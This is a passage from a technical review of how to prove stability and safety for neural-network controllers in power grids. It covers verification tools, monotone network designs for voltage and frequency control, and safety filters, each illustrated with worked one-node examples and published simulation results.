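*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) gives a good idea of the scale. The researchers trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together for several simulated systems, then tried to verify them with alpha-beta-CROWN and with dReal, an older general-purpose solver:

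| System | State variables | alpha-beta-CROWN | dReal | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and other small systems | 2 | 3 to 4 seconds | 2 minutes to 11 hours | return to a small region around the target |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 21 hours | no answer | the same |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 58 hours | – | the state never leaves a certain set |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | no proof | – | – |

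For the last system, the researchers ran more than a million simulated flights, and all of them reached the target. Yet a longer search could often still find states where the Lyapunov condition failed. Similarly, when the researchers trained cart and pole controllers without the second stage, which removes counterexamples, every controller passed the simulated runs but none passed verification. Some of these controllers may well be stable, but no one has proved it.

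Work from 2026 does not clearly extend certification to larger systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a controller that keeps an iron ball floating in a magnetic field, a system with three state variables. The November 2026 study on structured Lyapunov functions still lists higher-dimensional systems as future work.

Even a simplified grid model has two state variables per generator, an angle and a frequency, so a model with six generators has as many as the three-dimensional drone. The 39-node New England grid that Cui simulated has ten generators. Grids may be easier to analyse than drones in some respects, since much of their behaviour is well damped and engineers can exploit their physical structure. *Power System CBFs* (2026) reports that reachability analysis is feasible for grid models of moderate size, and that standard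 test problems now exist in the format of ARCH, a verification competition. But those results concern grid models in general, and including a deep network in the control loop makes the analysis harder.

### Verifying while training continues

A network that is still learning can be verified at intervals. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, built a system called Reintrainer that repeats three steps:

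1. It trains the controller for several rounds.
2. It verifies the required properties. If all of them hold and training has converged, it stops.
3. Otherwise it measures how far the controller is from each property and which inputs affect the output most, and adjusts the training rewards accordingly.

To measure the distance, Reintrainer varies a number in the property until the verifier's answer changes. For the one-node controller with a slope of 5, the tightest limit that a verifier can prove is ±0.075, which is 0.025 too wide. If more training lowers the slope to 4.4, the tightest provable limit becomes ±0.06, so the network is closer to satisfying the property even though it still fails. Earlier systems of this kind mostly learned from one counterexample at a time. Yang and colleagues report that Reintrainer achieved higher rewards and better compliance than the leading earlier method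 on six standard control tasks.

Reintrainer gives a guarantee only after training converges. Giraud and colleagues used a worst-case cost that applies a bound during training, but it only pushes the bound down and does not prevent updates that raise it.

To get a guarantee that holds through every update on the real grid, an operator could keep the last proven controller in service until a new one has been proven. Switching between controllers is also safe if they all shrink the same V over the same region, because V keeps falling whichever one is active. On the one-node grid, V = e² shrinks for any gain between 0 and 4.

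Checking every update is difficult because a proof can take longer than the interval between updates. At one update per second, a four-second proof would let the operator check every fourth controller. With a proof as slow as the one for the cart and pole, about 76,000 updates would pass before the first proof finished, and the controller in service would be nearly a day behind the latest version. Engineers working on adaptive flight control met the same difficulty decades ago. Some network designs avoid it by keeping the loop stable for any weights, so they need no check per update.

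### Reusing a proof after a small update

Starting the proof again after each update wastes work if the network has barely changed. The proof for the slope of 3 showed that the next deviation stays within ±0.025, which leaves a margin of 0.025 below the limit. Each unit of change in the action shifts the next deviation by 0.5. So if the verifier can show that an update changes the action by at most 0.05 anywhere in the band, the limit still holds and the verifier doesn't have to repeat the original proof. An update to a slope of 3.8 passes this check because it changes the action by at most 0.04, while an update to 5 fails it because the change can reach 0.10.

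This lets software answer the question that policy churn raised. An engineer can put the old and new networks in one calculation and bound the difference between their outputs over all permitted inputs, including situations that the update did not target. For a deep network, however, bounding this difference is itself a verification problem, and loose bounds could use up the margin even when the real change is harmless.

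Incremental verification reuses the splits instead. A finished proof records which boxes the software had to cut and where, and the same cuts usually still work well after a small update. On the one-node grid, the cut at zero works for every slope, so the verifier only has to recompute the bounds on each box. These are ±0.045 for a slope of 3.8, which completes the proof, and ±0.075 for a slope of 5, which immediately reveals the violation.

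Reusing the old proof's splits saves the search for them, but every box still needs new bounds. If the old proof used a billion boxes, the new one must compute bounds for a billion boxes too. Reuse also requires a first proof, so it can't help with systems like the twelve-variable drone, for which nobody has one.

### Bounding all the weights that training can reach

A more ambitious approach is to prove a property of all future controllers before training begins. If engineers could define a region that contains every set of weights training can produce, they could verify the whole region once.

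This works well on the one-node grid. Let training start from a gain of 1 with a step size of 0.5, and suppose that noisy data can shift each update by up to 0.05 in either direction:

new k = k + 0.5·(1 − 0.5k) ± 0.05 = 0.75k + 0.5 ± 0.05

Each update shrinks the existing uncertainty to three quarters of its size and adds a small amount, so the gain always stays between 1 and 2.2. Every gain in that range at least halves the deviation. This guarantee holds after every update in a run of any length, and the proof doesn't require seeing any of the data.

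Plain interval arithmetic treats the two k's in the middle expression as unrelated, so the computed uncertainty grows by a quarter at each update instead of shrinking. After eleven updates, the computed range extends from about −0.2 to 4.1, beyond both ends of the stable range, although the true gain is close to 2.

Abstract gradient training applies this idea to neural networks by tracking a range for every weight through each training step. It is usually used to limit the damage that a few corrupted training records could do. Most of the data is known in that case, so the ranges start narrow. For online learning on a grid, the ranges would have to cover every measurement the grid might produce. A deep network also multiplies uncertain weights from one layer by uncertain weights from the next, so the ranges tend to widen quickly over a long run. The method is therefore more promising for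 short fine-tuning with small steps than for training a controller from scratch.

### From the model to the real grid

All these proofs concern equations, and the one for the slope of 3 assumed X = 0.5. Engineers can allow for changes in X by also giving the verifier a range for X. For any X between 0.4 and 0.6, the next deviation stays within ±0.04, so the limit still holds.

The study on Lipschitz networks treats model error as a disturbance of limited size and concludes that the guarantee is exactly as certain as the bound on that error. If the bound holds with 99 per cent confidence, so does the guarantee. Finding the bound is a separate task that requires measurements of the real system, and it may be the harder task for a grid whose operator does not know the line parameters exactly.

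Checking a range of parameters does not help if the equations leave something out. Suppose the voltage measurement reaches the controller one step late. The slope of 3, which was stable with a margin, now makes the loop unstable. A deviation that has been steady at 0.04 when the controller switches on goes to −0.02 and then to −0.08, outside the band, and the swings keep growing. The delay lowers the stability limit on the slope from 4 to 2. A verifier would find the fault immediately if the model included the delay, but it cannot detect that the delay is missing.

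## Networks that keep the grid stable whatever their weights

A training update invalidates a stability proof only if the proof depends on the weights that the update changed. Engineers can avoid this by restricting the network's design so that the control loop is stable whatever the weights are. One proof then covers every controller that training produces, before and after convergence. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nobody can guarantee anything about a neural-network controller until it has converged.

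### A stability theorem for voltage control

Feng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for voltage control. They use the same model as the one-node example, v = X·q + v_env, but with a voltage and a reactive power for every node, so X becomes a matrix. They derive this model from the full power-flow equations by ignoring the power lost in the lines. The entry of X for two nodes is twice the total reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the lines that their routes to the substation share. Two houses at the far end of a street share almost the whole route, so an inverter at one strongly affects the voltage at the other.

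Each node has its own controller, which measures only the local voltage. At every step it changes the reactive power by ΔT·u, and it does nothing while the voltage is inside the permitted band. Feng and colleagues prove that the voltages return to the band after any disturbance if the controllers' slopes satisfy

−(2/ΔT)·X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0

Here ∂u/∂v is a matrix with the slope of each controller on its diagonal, and A ≺ B means that xᵀAx is smaller than xᵀBx for every non-zero vector x. The right-hand condition requires each controller to inject less reactive power as its voltage rises, and the left-hand condition limits how steep that response can be.

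With a single node, the matrices are ordinary numbers. For X = 0.5 and ΔT = 1, the slope of u must lie between −4 and 0, which corresponds to the gain range of 0 to 4 for droop control. The response no longer has to be a straight line, however, and can bend anywhere as long as every piece outside the band stays within these slope limits.

For one node, the proof goes like this:

1. Call the change in voltage over one step a move. Its size is ΔT·X times the controller's correction.
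2. Between one step and the next, the correction changes by the move times the average slope of the response curve between the two voltages.
3. The next move is therefore −(ΔT·X·average slope − 1) times the present one.
4. If every slope is between 0 and 4, this factor is between −1 and 1, so the moves die out.
5. The voltage can stop moving only where the correction is zero, which is inside the band.

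The Lyapunov function is the squared size of the move, weighted by X⁻¹ when there are several nodes:

V = (v − next v)ᵀ · X⁻¹ · (v − next v)

If a controller has no dead band, and its slope is 1 up to a deviation of 0.03 and 3 beyond it, a deviation of 0.10 leads to successive moves of 0.12, 0.01 and 0.005. If the slope beyond 0.03 is 5, as in the earlier two-unit controller, a deviation of 0.15 leads to moves of 0.315 and then 0.3525, so V grows.

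The limit on steepness also depends on neighbouring inverters. Suppose two houses each have X = 0.5 for their own inverter and 0.4 for the other's. A gain of 3 is stable if only one inverter is active. If both inverters use this gain and both voltages are 0.04 too high, each voltage falls by (0.5 + 0.4)·3·0.04 = 0.108 and ends up 0.068 too low, which is a larger error than before. The limit for two equal gains is about 2.2. An operator who connects more inverters to a street therefore has to lower the limit for those already there.

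The theorem doesn't limit how long the voltage takes to return. A gain of 0.001 is stable on the one-node grid, but the deviation takes about 1,390 steps to halve, or 23 minutes at one step per second. Feng and colleagues also give a stricter condition, which ensures that V falls by at least a fraction c at each step. On the one-node grid, c = 0.75 requires slopes between 1 and 3, and the deviation then at least halves at each step.

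### A network that can only slope one way

To meet the right-hand condition, Feng and colleagues use a network design from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*. For a voltage that is x above the band, the correction is

w₁·max(x, 0) + w₂·max(x − b₂, 0) + w₃·max(x − b₃, 0) + …

with thresholds b₂, b₃ and so on in increasing order. A mirror image handles voltages below the band. The units switch on one after another as x grows, so the slope is w₁ at first, then w₁ + w₂, then w₁ + w₂ + w₃. The correction always rises with x if each of these sums is positive.

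The training algorithm can adjust the sums directly and calculate the w's from them. It then only has to keep the sums positive, for instance by calculating each one as the square of a trained number plus a tiny positive constant. The curve then rises whatever numbers an update produces. With enough units, the network can approximate any reasonably smooth rising curve through zero to any desired accuracy.

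This construction does not limit the steepness, however. The two-unit controller with slopes of 1 and 5 fits the construction but is unstable for large disturbances. Feng and colleagues reply that real inverters typically act thousands of times a second, so the left-hand condition usually holds without any effort. On the one-node grid, training is unlikely to reach the limit of 4,000 that applies at millisecond steps.

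In their own experiments, which used one-second steps, they checked the left-hand condition for every trained controller. On the 13-node test grid, it holds if the controllers act more than 0.82 times a second, so at once a second the margin was only about 22 per cent. At that rate, the design alone does not guarantee stability throughout training, because an update could make the curve too steep.

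### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations of two standard distribution grids, or feeders, with 13 and 123 nodes ("buses"). They modelled each feeder in a simplified single-phase form and with all three phases of a real supply. They used the same algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), to train the restricted network and an unrestricted one, and to find the best slope for a linear rule. They then tested each controller on 500 disturbances per feeder.

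The restricted network brought the voltages back into the band every time. The unrestricted network often failed, as the results of Feng and colleagues show:

| Feeder | Unrestricted network: share of disturbances it failed to correct | Mean steps to recover: linear rule | Restricted network | Unrestricted network, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-bus, single-phase | about 4% | 5.31 | 4.47 | 2.31 |
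| 123-bus, single-phase | about 63% | 41.30 | 32.35 | 29.11 |
| 13-bus, three-phase | about 66% | 19.75 | 14.61 | 5.39 |
| 123-bus, three-phase | 57.2% | 18.18 | 12.70 | 6.12 |

On the three-phase 13-bus feeder, the unrestricted network stabilised only about 34 per cent of the cases. When it succeeded, it was nearly three times as fast as the restricted network and used less reactive power, with an average of 18.42 megavars against 29.94 for the restricted network and 46.55 for the linear rule.

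Feng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and the expressiveness of the network. The linear rule is the least expressive, with one adjustable number per controller. The restricted network is more expressive and recovers faster. The unrestricted network can learn responses that are faster still, but also ones that destabilise the grid.

The last column probably exaggerates how much the restriction slows the controller, because it leaves out every disturbance that the unrestricted network failed to correct, and those may have been the harder ones. On three-phase feeders, the restricted design also uses a separate controller for each phase, so it cannot coordinate them. Feng and colleagues list a monotone network with several inputs and outputs as future work, and such a network might recover some of the lost speed.

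Feng and colleagues also tested model predictive control on the single-phase 13-bus feeder. This method uses a known X to plan 30 steps ahead and replans at every step. It needed 4.55 steps on average to recover, slightly more than the restricted network's 4.47, and took 450 milliseconds to choose each action, compared with 0.37 for the network. They attribute the small difference in recovery time to the planner's reliance on the linear model, whereas the network had learned from a simulator that used the full power-flow equations.

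### Capping the slope as well

Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, build both conditions into the network. They give each node i a maximum slope kᵢ, chosen so that

0 ≺ diag(k₁, k₂, …) ≺ 2·X⁻¹

and keep the slope of every piece of its curve between 0 and kᵢ. (They count each control step as one unit of time, so ΔT does not appear.) Every update then produces a controller that meets the stability condition, even with long steps.

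The drawback is that the engineer has to know X. Cui and colleagues propose estimating it from smart-meter readings, which can arrive as rarely as once a day because they are used only to design the controllers. An upper bound on X is enough. If X on the one-node grid could be anything up to 1, a maximum slope just below 2 is safe for every value in that range.

Giving every node the same cap is simplest, but it can restrict the slopes much more than necessary. In a two-node example from Cui and colleagues, X has 0.20 and 0.97 on its diagonal and −0.16 elsewhere. A shared cap would be about 2.0, set mainly by the more sensitive node. Maximising the product of the caps instead gives about 7.3 for the first node and 1.5 for the second, which nearly triples the area of permitted slope combinations.

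On a simulated 33-bus feeder, the average cost was 0.44 for the best linear rule, 0.38 for networks with a shared cap and 0.36 for networks with individual caps. Cui and colleagues also trained an unrestricted network on this feeder. Its training cost settled, but the voltages oscillated widely when it controlled the simulated grid, much as the frequency did with Cui's unrestricted network on the New England grid.

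### When the weights change between two actions

In online learning, an update can replace the controller before the voltage has recovered. This is safe if all the controllers decrease the same Lyapunov function, but the function that Feng and colleagues use depends on the controller's response, so each update also changes the function.

For the single-phase model, another function works for all the controllers at once. Let e be the vector of voltage deviations from nominal and c the vector of corrections, so that the next e is e − ΔT·X·c. Then

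W = eᵀ·X⁻¹·e

changes over one step by

−ΔT·(2·cᵀe − ΔT·cᵀXc)

The bracket is positive whenever the slopes meet the two conditions and at least one controller is acting. W does not contain the weights, so updating them at every step cannot make the swings build up, even during the switch from one controller to the next, provided that the network's design enforces both slope conditions.

Online learning could still make the recovery very slow, for example if updates moved all the slopes towards zero. A minimum slope outside the band would prevent this.

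### Delays, equipment limits and uncontrolled nodes

The voltage theorem assumes that each controller acts on the present voltage, without delay. As the previous section showed, a measurement that arrives one step late halves the one-node limit from 4 to 2. Faster control steps do not help if the delay stays the same. At millisecond steps, measurements that are a tenth of a second old reduce the limit from 4,000 to about 31. The assumption that fast inverters need no cap on the slope therefore holds only if the whole process from measurement to action is fast.

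Feng and colleagues assume that the correction can grow without bound as the deviation grows. Equipment limits cap the size of each correction, which breaks this assumption but does not necessarily harm stability. On the one-node grid, a maximum correction of 0.05 moves the voltage by 0.025 per step, so a deviation of 0.15 returns to the edge of the band in four steps, and W continues to fall.

A cap on the inverter's total reactive power is more serious. If the inverter can absorb at most 0.1, it can lower the voltage by at most 0.05, and a disturbance of 0.15 leaves the voltage 0.10 too high until conditions change. No choice of weights can fix this, so an operator also has to check that the inverters have enough capacity for the disturbances the guarantee should cover.

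**Nodes without a controller.** The guarantee covers only nodes that have a controller. In the single-phase tests, these were 3 of the 13 buses in one network and 14 of the 123 in the other. Correcting the voltage at one node can push a neighbour out of the band. Suppose a controlled node is 0.10 below nominal and its uncontrolled neighbour is 0.03 above, with the same values of X as for the two houses above. The controller has to inject 0.1 to bring its node back to the edge of the band, which raises the neighbour to 0.07 above nominal, outside the band. Feng and colleagues suggest communication between nearby nodes as a possible remedy.

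The linear model leaves out terms that grow with the square of the current, so it is least accurate on heavily loaded lines. The simulations used the full equations, and the restricted network did not fail in any of the 2,000 simulated disturbances. This is good evidence that the simplification had little effect on the result under those conditions, but the proof does not extend to the full equations.

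### Frequency control

The corresponding theorem for frequency needs less information about the grid. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, the Lyapunov function resembles the energy of weights connected by springs. One part grows with the square of each node's frequency deviation, like the energy of motion, and another with the differences in voltage angle between nodes, like the energy in stretched springs. (A small extra term makes the total fall at a guaranteed rate.)

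If a controller's action always rises with frequency, the controller removes energy whenever the frequency is away from its settling value, as does the natural damping D. This condition sets no upper limit on the slope and does not involve the grid's inertia or layout, so the grid the network trained on affects its performance but not its stability.

Control engineers call these dissipativity arguments. They show that no component releases more energy than it has taken in, so connected components can't drive each other into growing swings.

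Equipment limits cause less trouble here than in voltage control. When the controller reaches its maximum power, its response stops growing, but D continues to damp the oscillation, so the proof allows such limits. The proof assumes lines without resistance, constant voltages and an initial angle difference of less than 90 degrees between connected nodes. A severe fault can violate the last condition. The restricted network also kept the grid stable in simulations that included more detailed generators and the circuits inverters use to measure frequency.

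The missing slope limit comes from treating control as continuous. For a single isolated node that acts every Δt seconds, the simulation equations in the same paper give

new ω = (1 − (D + k)·Δt/M)·ω

so the gain k has to be below 2M/Δt − D. As inverters replace conventional plants and the inertia M falls, this limit falls too. It is high when Δt is small, but, as with voltage, a delay could lower it considerably.

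Primary control stops the frequency from falling but normally leaves it slightly off its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. Secondary control restores the nominal value over roughly 30 seconds to 10 minutes. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022) use a monotone network for secondary control too in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*. Each node keeps a running total, s, of its past frequency deviations and of the differences between its marginal cost and its neighbours', and its power output is a function of s.

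In the established version of this method, the function is a straight line. Jiang and colleagues replace it with a network that must strictly increase with s and be zero at s = 0. The total can stop changing everywhere only if the frequency is nominal and all nodes have the same marginal cost, which means they share the work at the lowest cost. This holds for any weights, so training affects only how the grid reaches this state.

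The guarantee relies on the same simplified grid model, on communication between nodes, and on the nodes being able to supply the missing power. If a plant fails and the rest cannot make up the shortfall, no permitted output restores the frequency, and s continues to grow. After the plant returns, s may take a long time to fall back.

### Keeping the frequency within limits

Even in a stable grid, the frequency can briefly cross a limit that triggers load shedding. In *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yuan, Zhao and Cortés construct networks that keep the grid stable and the frequency within its limits. As the frequency approaches its upper limit, the design forces the controller to reduce its power injection so that the frequency cannot rise further once it reaches the limit. Near the lower limit, the controller must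 instead increase its injection to stop the frequency from falling further.

Yuan and colleagues also loosen the stability condition. A monotone controller removes energy at every node, but stability requires only that the total energy fall. They give each node a budget for adding energy. The budgets are positive at some nodes and negative at others, and they sum to zero. Neighbours calculate them by exchanging messages, and the budgets fall to zero once the frequency is close to normal. A controller may also push slightly in the wrong direction if natural damping more than offsets this. The neural network can then learn responses that the monotone design excludes.

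This flexibility requires more information, because each node has to know its own damping, the power on its lines and the local imbalance between supply and demand. The proof assumes that the disturbance ends after a finite time, that the grid starts close enough to its settling point, and that the controller can deliver whatever power is needed to keep the frequency within the limit. If a battery has to absorb 8 megawatts but can absorb only 5, the frequency crosses the limit even though the controller issues the correct command.

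### Networks that react only to surprises

These voltage and primary-frequency controllers are arguably not opaque. Each single-phase network has one input and one hidden layer, so an engineer could plot its whole response. The proofs don't use such a plot, but they also don't show that the approach works for networks with many inputs and an internal memory.

Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, cover that case with a design based on the Youla parameterisation, which control theorists developed for linear systems in the 1970s. It combines three components:

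- A base controller that already stabilises the system. On a grid, this could be a droop controller with a suitable gain.
- An observer, which uses a model of the system to predict the next measurement.
- A neural network that receives the difference between the actual measurement and the prediction, called the surprise, and adds its own action to that of the base controller.

The observer receives the network's actions and includes their effect in its prediction. If the model is linear and exact, differences between predicted and measured behaviour come only from outside disturbances and initial errors in the prediction. The network's actions therefore never return to it as an input, so they create no new feedback loop, and any network that is stable by itself leaves the whole system stable.

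For the network, Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which has an internal memory. By design, two copies of a REN that receive the same inputs always come to behave alike, even if their initial memories differ. This holds for every setting of the weights, so engineers can train the network with standard algorithms and without constraining the weights. For linear systems with an exact model, the combination can represent every controller that gives the closed loop this same convergence and a limited response to disturbances.

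On the one-node grid, suppose the base controller has a gain of 1 and the added correction is g times the surprise. After a sudden voltage deviation of 0.04, g = 1 removes it in one step. With g = 10, the deviation first swings to −0.18, far outside the band, and then halves at every step. The loop is stable for any g, but a large g can still push the voltage outside its limits.

An accurate model matters more here than in the monotone designs. If the observer uses X = 0.5 but the true value is 0.6, it mispredicts the effect of the network's own action, and part of that effect returns to the network as prediction error. The loop is then unstable for g above 7, including g = 10, which was stable with the exact model.

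If the system is nonlinear, even an exact model may not be enough to guarantee the strong form of stability, in which runs from different starting points converge. Barbara and colleagues give an example with a constant, unknown disturbance in which two such runs never converge, although the network and the base system are each stable. The deviations stay bounded, so the network does not cause a runaway.

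The remedy is to limit how strongly the network can respond to surprises. On the one-node grid, the loop stays stable for any constant X from 0.4 to 0.6 if g is kept between 0 and 7. Larger errors in the model require a tighter limit, so an engineer who knows less about the grid has to restrict the network's response more.

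## Safety filters that correct a learning controller's actions

Engineers can also leave the network unrestricted and check its output. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action before it reaches the grid and replaces any action that would break a limit. The check uses a model of the grid and the latest measurements, but not the network's weights, so it still applies however an update changes the network. The filter can therefore give a guarantee that holds through every update, without anyone having to verify the network.

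While the controller runs, the filter only has to check one action in one state at a time. Engineers do most of the work beforehand, when they calculate which states and actions are safe.

### Invariant sets

An action that keeps the grid within its limits for one step can still be unsafe, because it may lead to a state where no further action can prevent a breach. For example, the grid's frequency can be within its limits but falling too fast for the available power to stop it in time. Filters therefore rely on an invariant set, which is a set of states that are all within the limits. From each of these states, at least one permitted action keeps the grid in the set despite any disturbance up to a stated size. If the grid starts in the set and the filter allows only such actions, the grid stays there.

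Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, write the safe actions in state x as

Ω(x) = {u in U : the next x is in S for every d in D}

where U contains the permitted actions, D the possible disturbances, and S is the invariant set. On the one-node grid with X = 0.5 and ΔT = 1, suppose that outside conditions can shift the voltage by up to 0.01 per step and that the correction u can be at most 0.2 in either direction:

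new e = e − 0.5·u + d

To keep the new deviation within ±0.05 for every d, the filter has to keep e − 0.5·u within ±0.04, so u must lie between 2·(e − 0.04) and 2·(e + 0.04). At the upper edge of the band, where e = 0.05, this allows corrections from 0.02 to 0.18. A safe action exists everywhere in the band, so the whole band is an invariant set. If the largest possible correction were 0.01, the inverter could lower the voltage by only 0.005 per step while disturbances could raise it by 0.01, and no part of the band would be invariant.

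When the deviation is 0.04, corrections from 0 to 0.16 are safe. A network with a gain of 5 outputs a correction of 0.20, which would take the deviation to −0.06 even without a disturbance, so the filter has to reduce the correction.

### Four ways to keep an action safe

Filters differ in what they do with such a proposal:

- **Switching to a backup controller.** A simpler controller that engineers already know to be safe takes over for that step. Droop control with a gain of 1 would correct by 0.04 and bring the deviation to 0.02.
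- **Projection.** The filter carries out the safe action closest to the proposed one. Here that is 0.16, which brings the deviation to −0.04.
- **Mapping.** The filter rescales the network's whole output range to fit the safe set, so that every output stands for a different safe action. If the network's output runs from −1 to 1, an output of 1 could mean a correction of 0.16 and an output of −1 a correction of 0.
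- **Masking.** If the network chooses from a list, the filter deletes the unsafe options first. From 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 it would delete 0.20, and the network would take its favourite among the rest.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies mapping as a kind of masking because both allow the network to choose only safe actions.

Projection changes the action as little as possible, but it needs a description of the safe set and usually an optimisation at every step. Switching to a backup controller can require less. For a simulated pendulum, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used a filter that simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup controller for up to 100 more. If the pendulum would leave its limits at any of these steps,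 the backup controller takes over immediately.

With projection, the network with a gain of 5 behaves like droop control with a gain of 4. The voltage stays within its limits, but its deviation swings between 0.04 and −0.04 indefinitely. An engineer who also wants stability can add a second condition, such as requiring the deviation to shrink by at least a quarter at each step when there is no disturbance. At a deviation of 0.04, this lowers the largest permitted correction from 0.16 to 0.14.

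### Frequency control with a closed-form filter

Tabas and Zhang built a mapping filter for a simulated grid with nine nodes, three generators, three controllable inverter-based resources and three varying loads. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds:

1. Before training, an optimisation program finds a large invariant set together with a linear controller that keeps the grid inside it. The set has flat sides, so a list of linear inequalities describes it.
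2. At each step, the filter works out the safe actions for the current state. They also form a flat-sided set, which contains the linear controller's action.
3. A neural network with two layers of 256 units outputs numbers between −1 and 1.
4. A formula called the gauge map takes the linear controller's action as the centre and stretches the network's output so that its outer edge falls on the edge of the safe set.

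On the one-node grid, a linear controller with a gain of 1 corrects a deviation of 0.04 by 0.04. The safe range extends 0.12 above this value and 0.04 below it. A network output of v therefore becomes

u = 0.04 + 0.12·v if v is positive, and u = 0.04 + 0.04·v if v is negative

The filter evaluates a formula like this instead of solving an optimisation problem at every step. Tabas and Zhang prove that the network and filter together can approximate any controller that keeps the grid in the set, so the design excludes only behaviour that would take the grid out of that set. Monotone networks, by contrast, also exclude some stable controllers.

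In the experiment, the generators' rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their normal values. The filtered controller kept them within this limit throughout training, which began with random weights and lasted 200 episodes of five seconds each. In later tests, it also had lower costs than the linear controller.

Tabas and Zhang trained a second network without a filter and added a penalty for violations to its training objective. The network exceeded the limit in early episodes and then learned to stay within it. In testing, however, it exceeded the limits again, so an operator who had installed it once the violations stopped would have had an unsafe controller. As with Cui's unrestricted network, its training had covered only a limited number of disturbances. The filtered controller stayed within the limits when tested from the same starting point and under the same disturbances.

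The test provides little evidence about the effect of errors in the grid model, because the simulated grid appears to follow the same linearised equations that the researchers used to compute the invariant set. They suggest treating such errors as extra disturbances and leave changes in the grid's layout to future work.

### Line switching with a one-step check

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a filter, called a shield, meant to prevent line overloads. The controller can disconnect one line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead and blocks the action if any line would carry more than 98 per cent of its limit. According to the appendix, the controller then does nothing, but the main text describes a search for the permitted action closest to the blocked one.

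The safety check is a one-step prediction, not a proof, although the paper calls safety a hard invariant. It doesn't establish that a safe action will exist at the following step. Doing nothing may not be safe either, since a line failure can leave the remaining lines already overloaded. Malik lists the one-step horizon as a limitation.

Malik trained the networks on a grid with 14 substations and tested them with fixed weights in episodes of up to 200 steps. Some tests used a two-level controller, in which the network picks a general switching goal and a lower level carries it out. A peak load of 1 means that the busiest line reached its limit:

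| Test | Controller | Mean steps survived | Mean peak load | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Plain network | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | Plain network with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| After a line outage | Plain network | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Plain network with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Plain network | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
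| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level controller | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the time that the plain network kept the grid running. But the average peak load was still 1.14, so the shield did not enforce its limit. The two-level controller did much better. The shield blocked only one of its actions in every four episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from the controller itself. Malik does not report how the two-level controller performed after an outage without the shield.

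On the larger grid, every version survived to the end. The plain network without a shield had almost the same peak load as the full system, but the shield made a clear difference to the two-level controller. These results suggest that a one-step check can help, but an operator who needs a guarantee would also have to show that a safe action is always available.

### A guarantee about the model

With a safety filter, engineers have to justify the grid model instead of the neural network. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) argues for this approach in aircraft certification, where a neural network may be too complex to verify or may continue to learn in flight. The manufacturer would instead have to show that the filter's mathematics is correct and that its models of the aircraft, disturbances and delays are adequate. The paper adds that this argument covers only hazards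 that the filter's constraints rule out. On a power grid, for example, a filter that constrains only voltage does not prevent an overloaded line.

Suppose a change elsewhere in the grid has doubled X to 1, but the filter still assumes 0.5. At a deviation of 0.04, projection allows a correction of 0.16, which moves the voltage to 0.12 below nominal, far outside the band. If the engineer had designed the filter for any X between 0.5 and 1, it would have capped the correction at 0.08 and the voltage would have stayed in the band.

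Krasowski and colleagues write that the model can be much simpler than the real system, provided its error bounds cover everything relevant to safety. They add that this kind of hard guarantee is not possible without such a model. Engineers can check the error bounds against the real system's recorded behaviour.

In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) measured what a simplified model leaves out. Their filters add a correction to the droop response of inverters and contain no learned controller. Each filter uses a control barrier function, which measures the distance to a limit. The filter caps how fast this distance can shrink, and the cap falls to zero at the limit.

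An ideal filter of this kind would need information from the whole grid, so each inverter runs an approximation that uses only its own frequency and that frequency's rate of change. (*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change can amplify measurement noise.) The researchers designed the filters on a reduced model of the 39-node New England grid and tested them on a detailed one that included the inverters' electronics.

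After sudden load increases totalling 525 megawatts, the filters kept the frequency at the inverters within 0.07 hertz of nominal in both models. Without the filters, the frequency fell below the limit at several inverters. The researchers then slowed the filters' response. There were no violations up to a time constant of about 0.012 seconds. Beyond that, violations began earlier and grew faster in the detailed model than in the reduced one. An engineer who had tested only the reduced model could have chosen a filter that was too slow.

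If no good model exists, a second neural network can learn to check the controller's actions. Bi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Make Safe Decisions in Power System*, tried this for emergency load shedding. One network proposes how much load to disconnect, and another estimates how far the grid would then be from voltage collapse. If the estimated margin is too small, the filter adjusts the proposal step by step until the margin is large enough.

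In 100 extreme cases on the New England grid that were not used in training, violations fell from 26 to 6, but load shedding rose by about 17 per cent. On a simplified model of the Guangdong provincial grid, violations fell from 12 to none. Bi and colleagues attribute the six remaining violations to rare cases that the estimator had not captured. A guarantee would require verifying the estimator, which is itself a deep network.

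### Overcautious filters and missing safe actions

A filter may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one, so any approximations in its calculations must be conservative. Krasowski and colleagues report that one of the most general methods for finding invariant sets becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. Faster methods use simpler shapes, which can leave out safe states.

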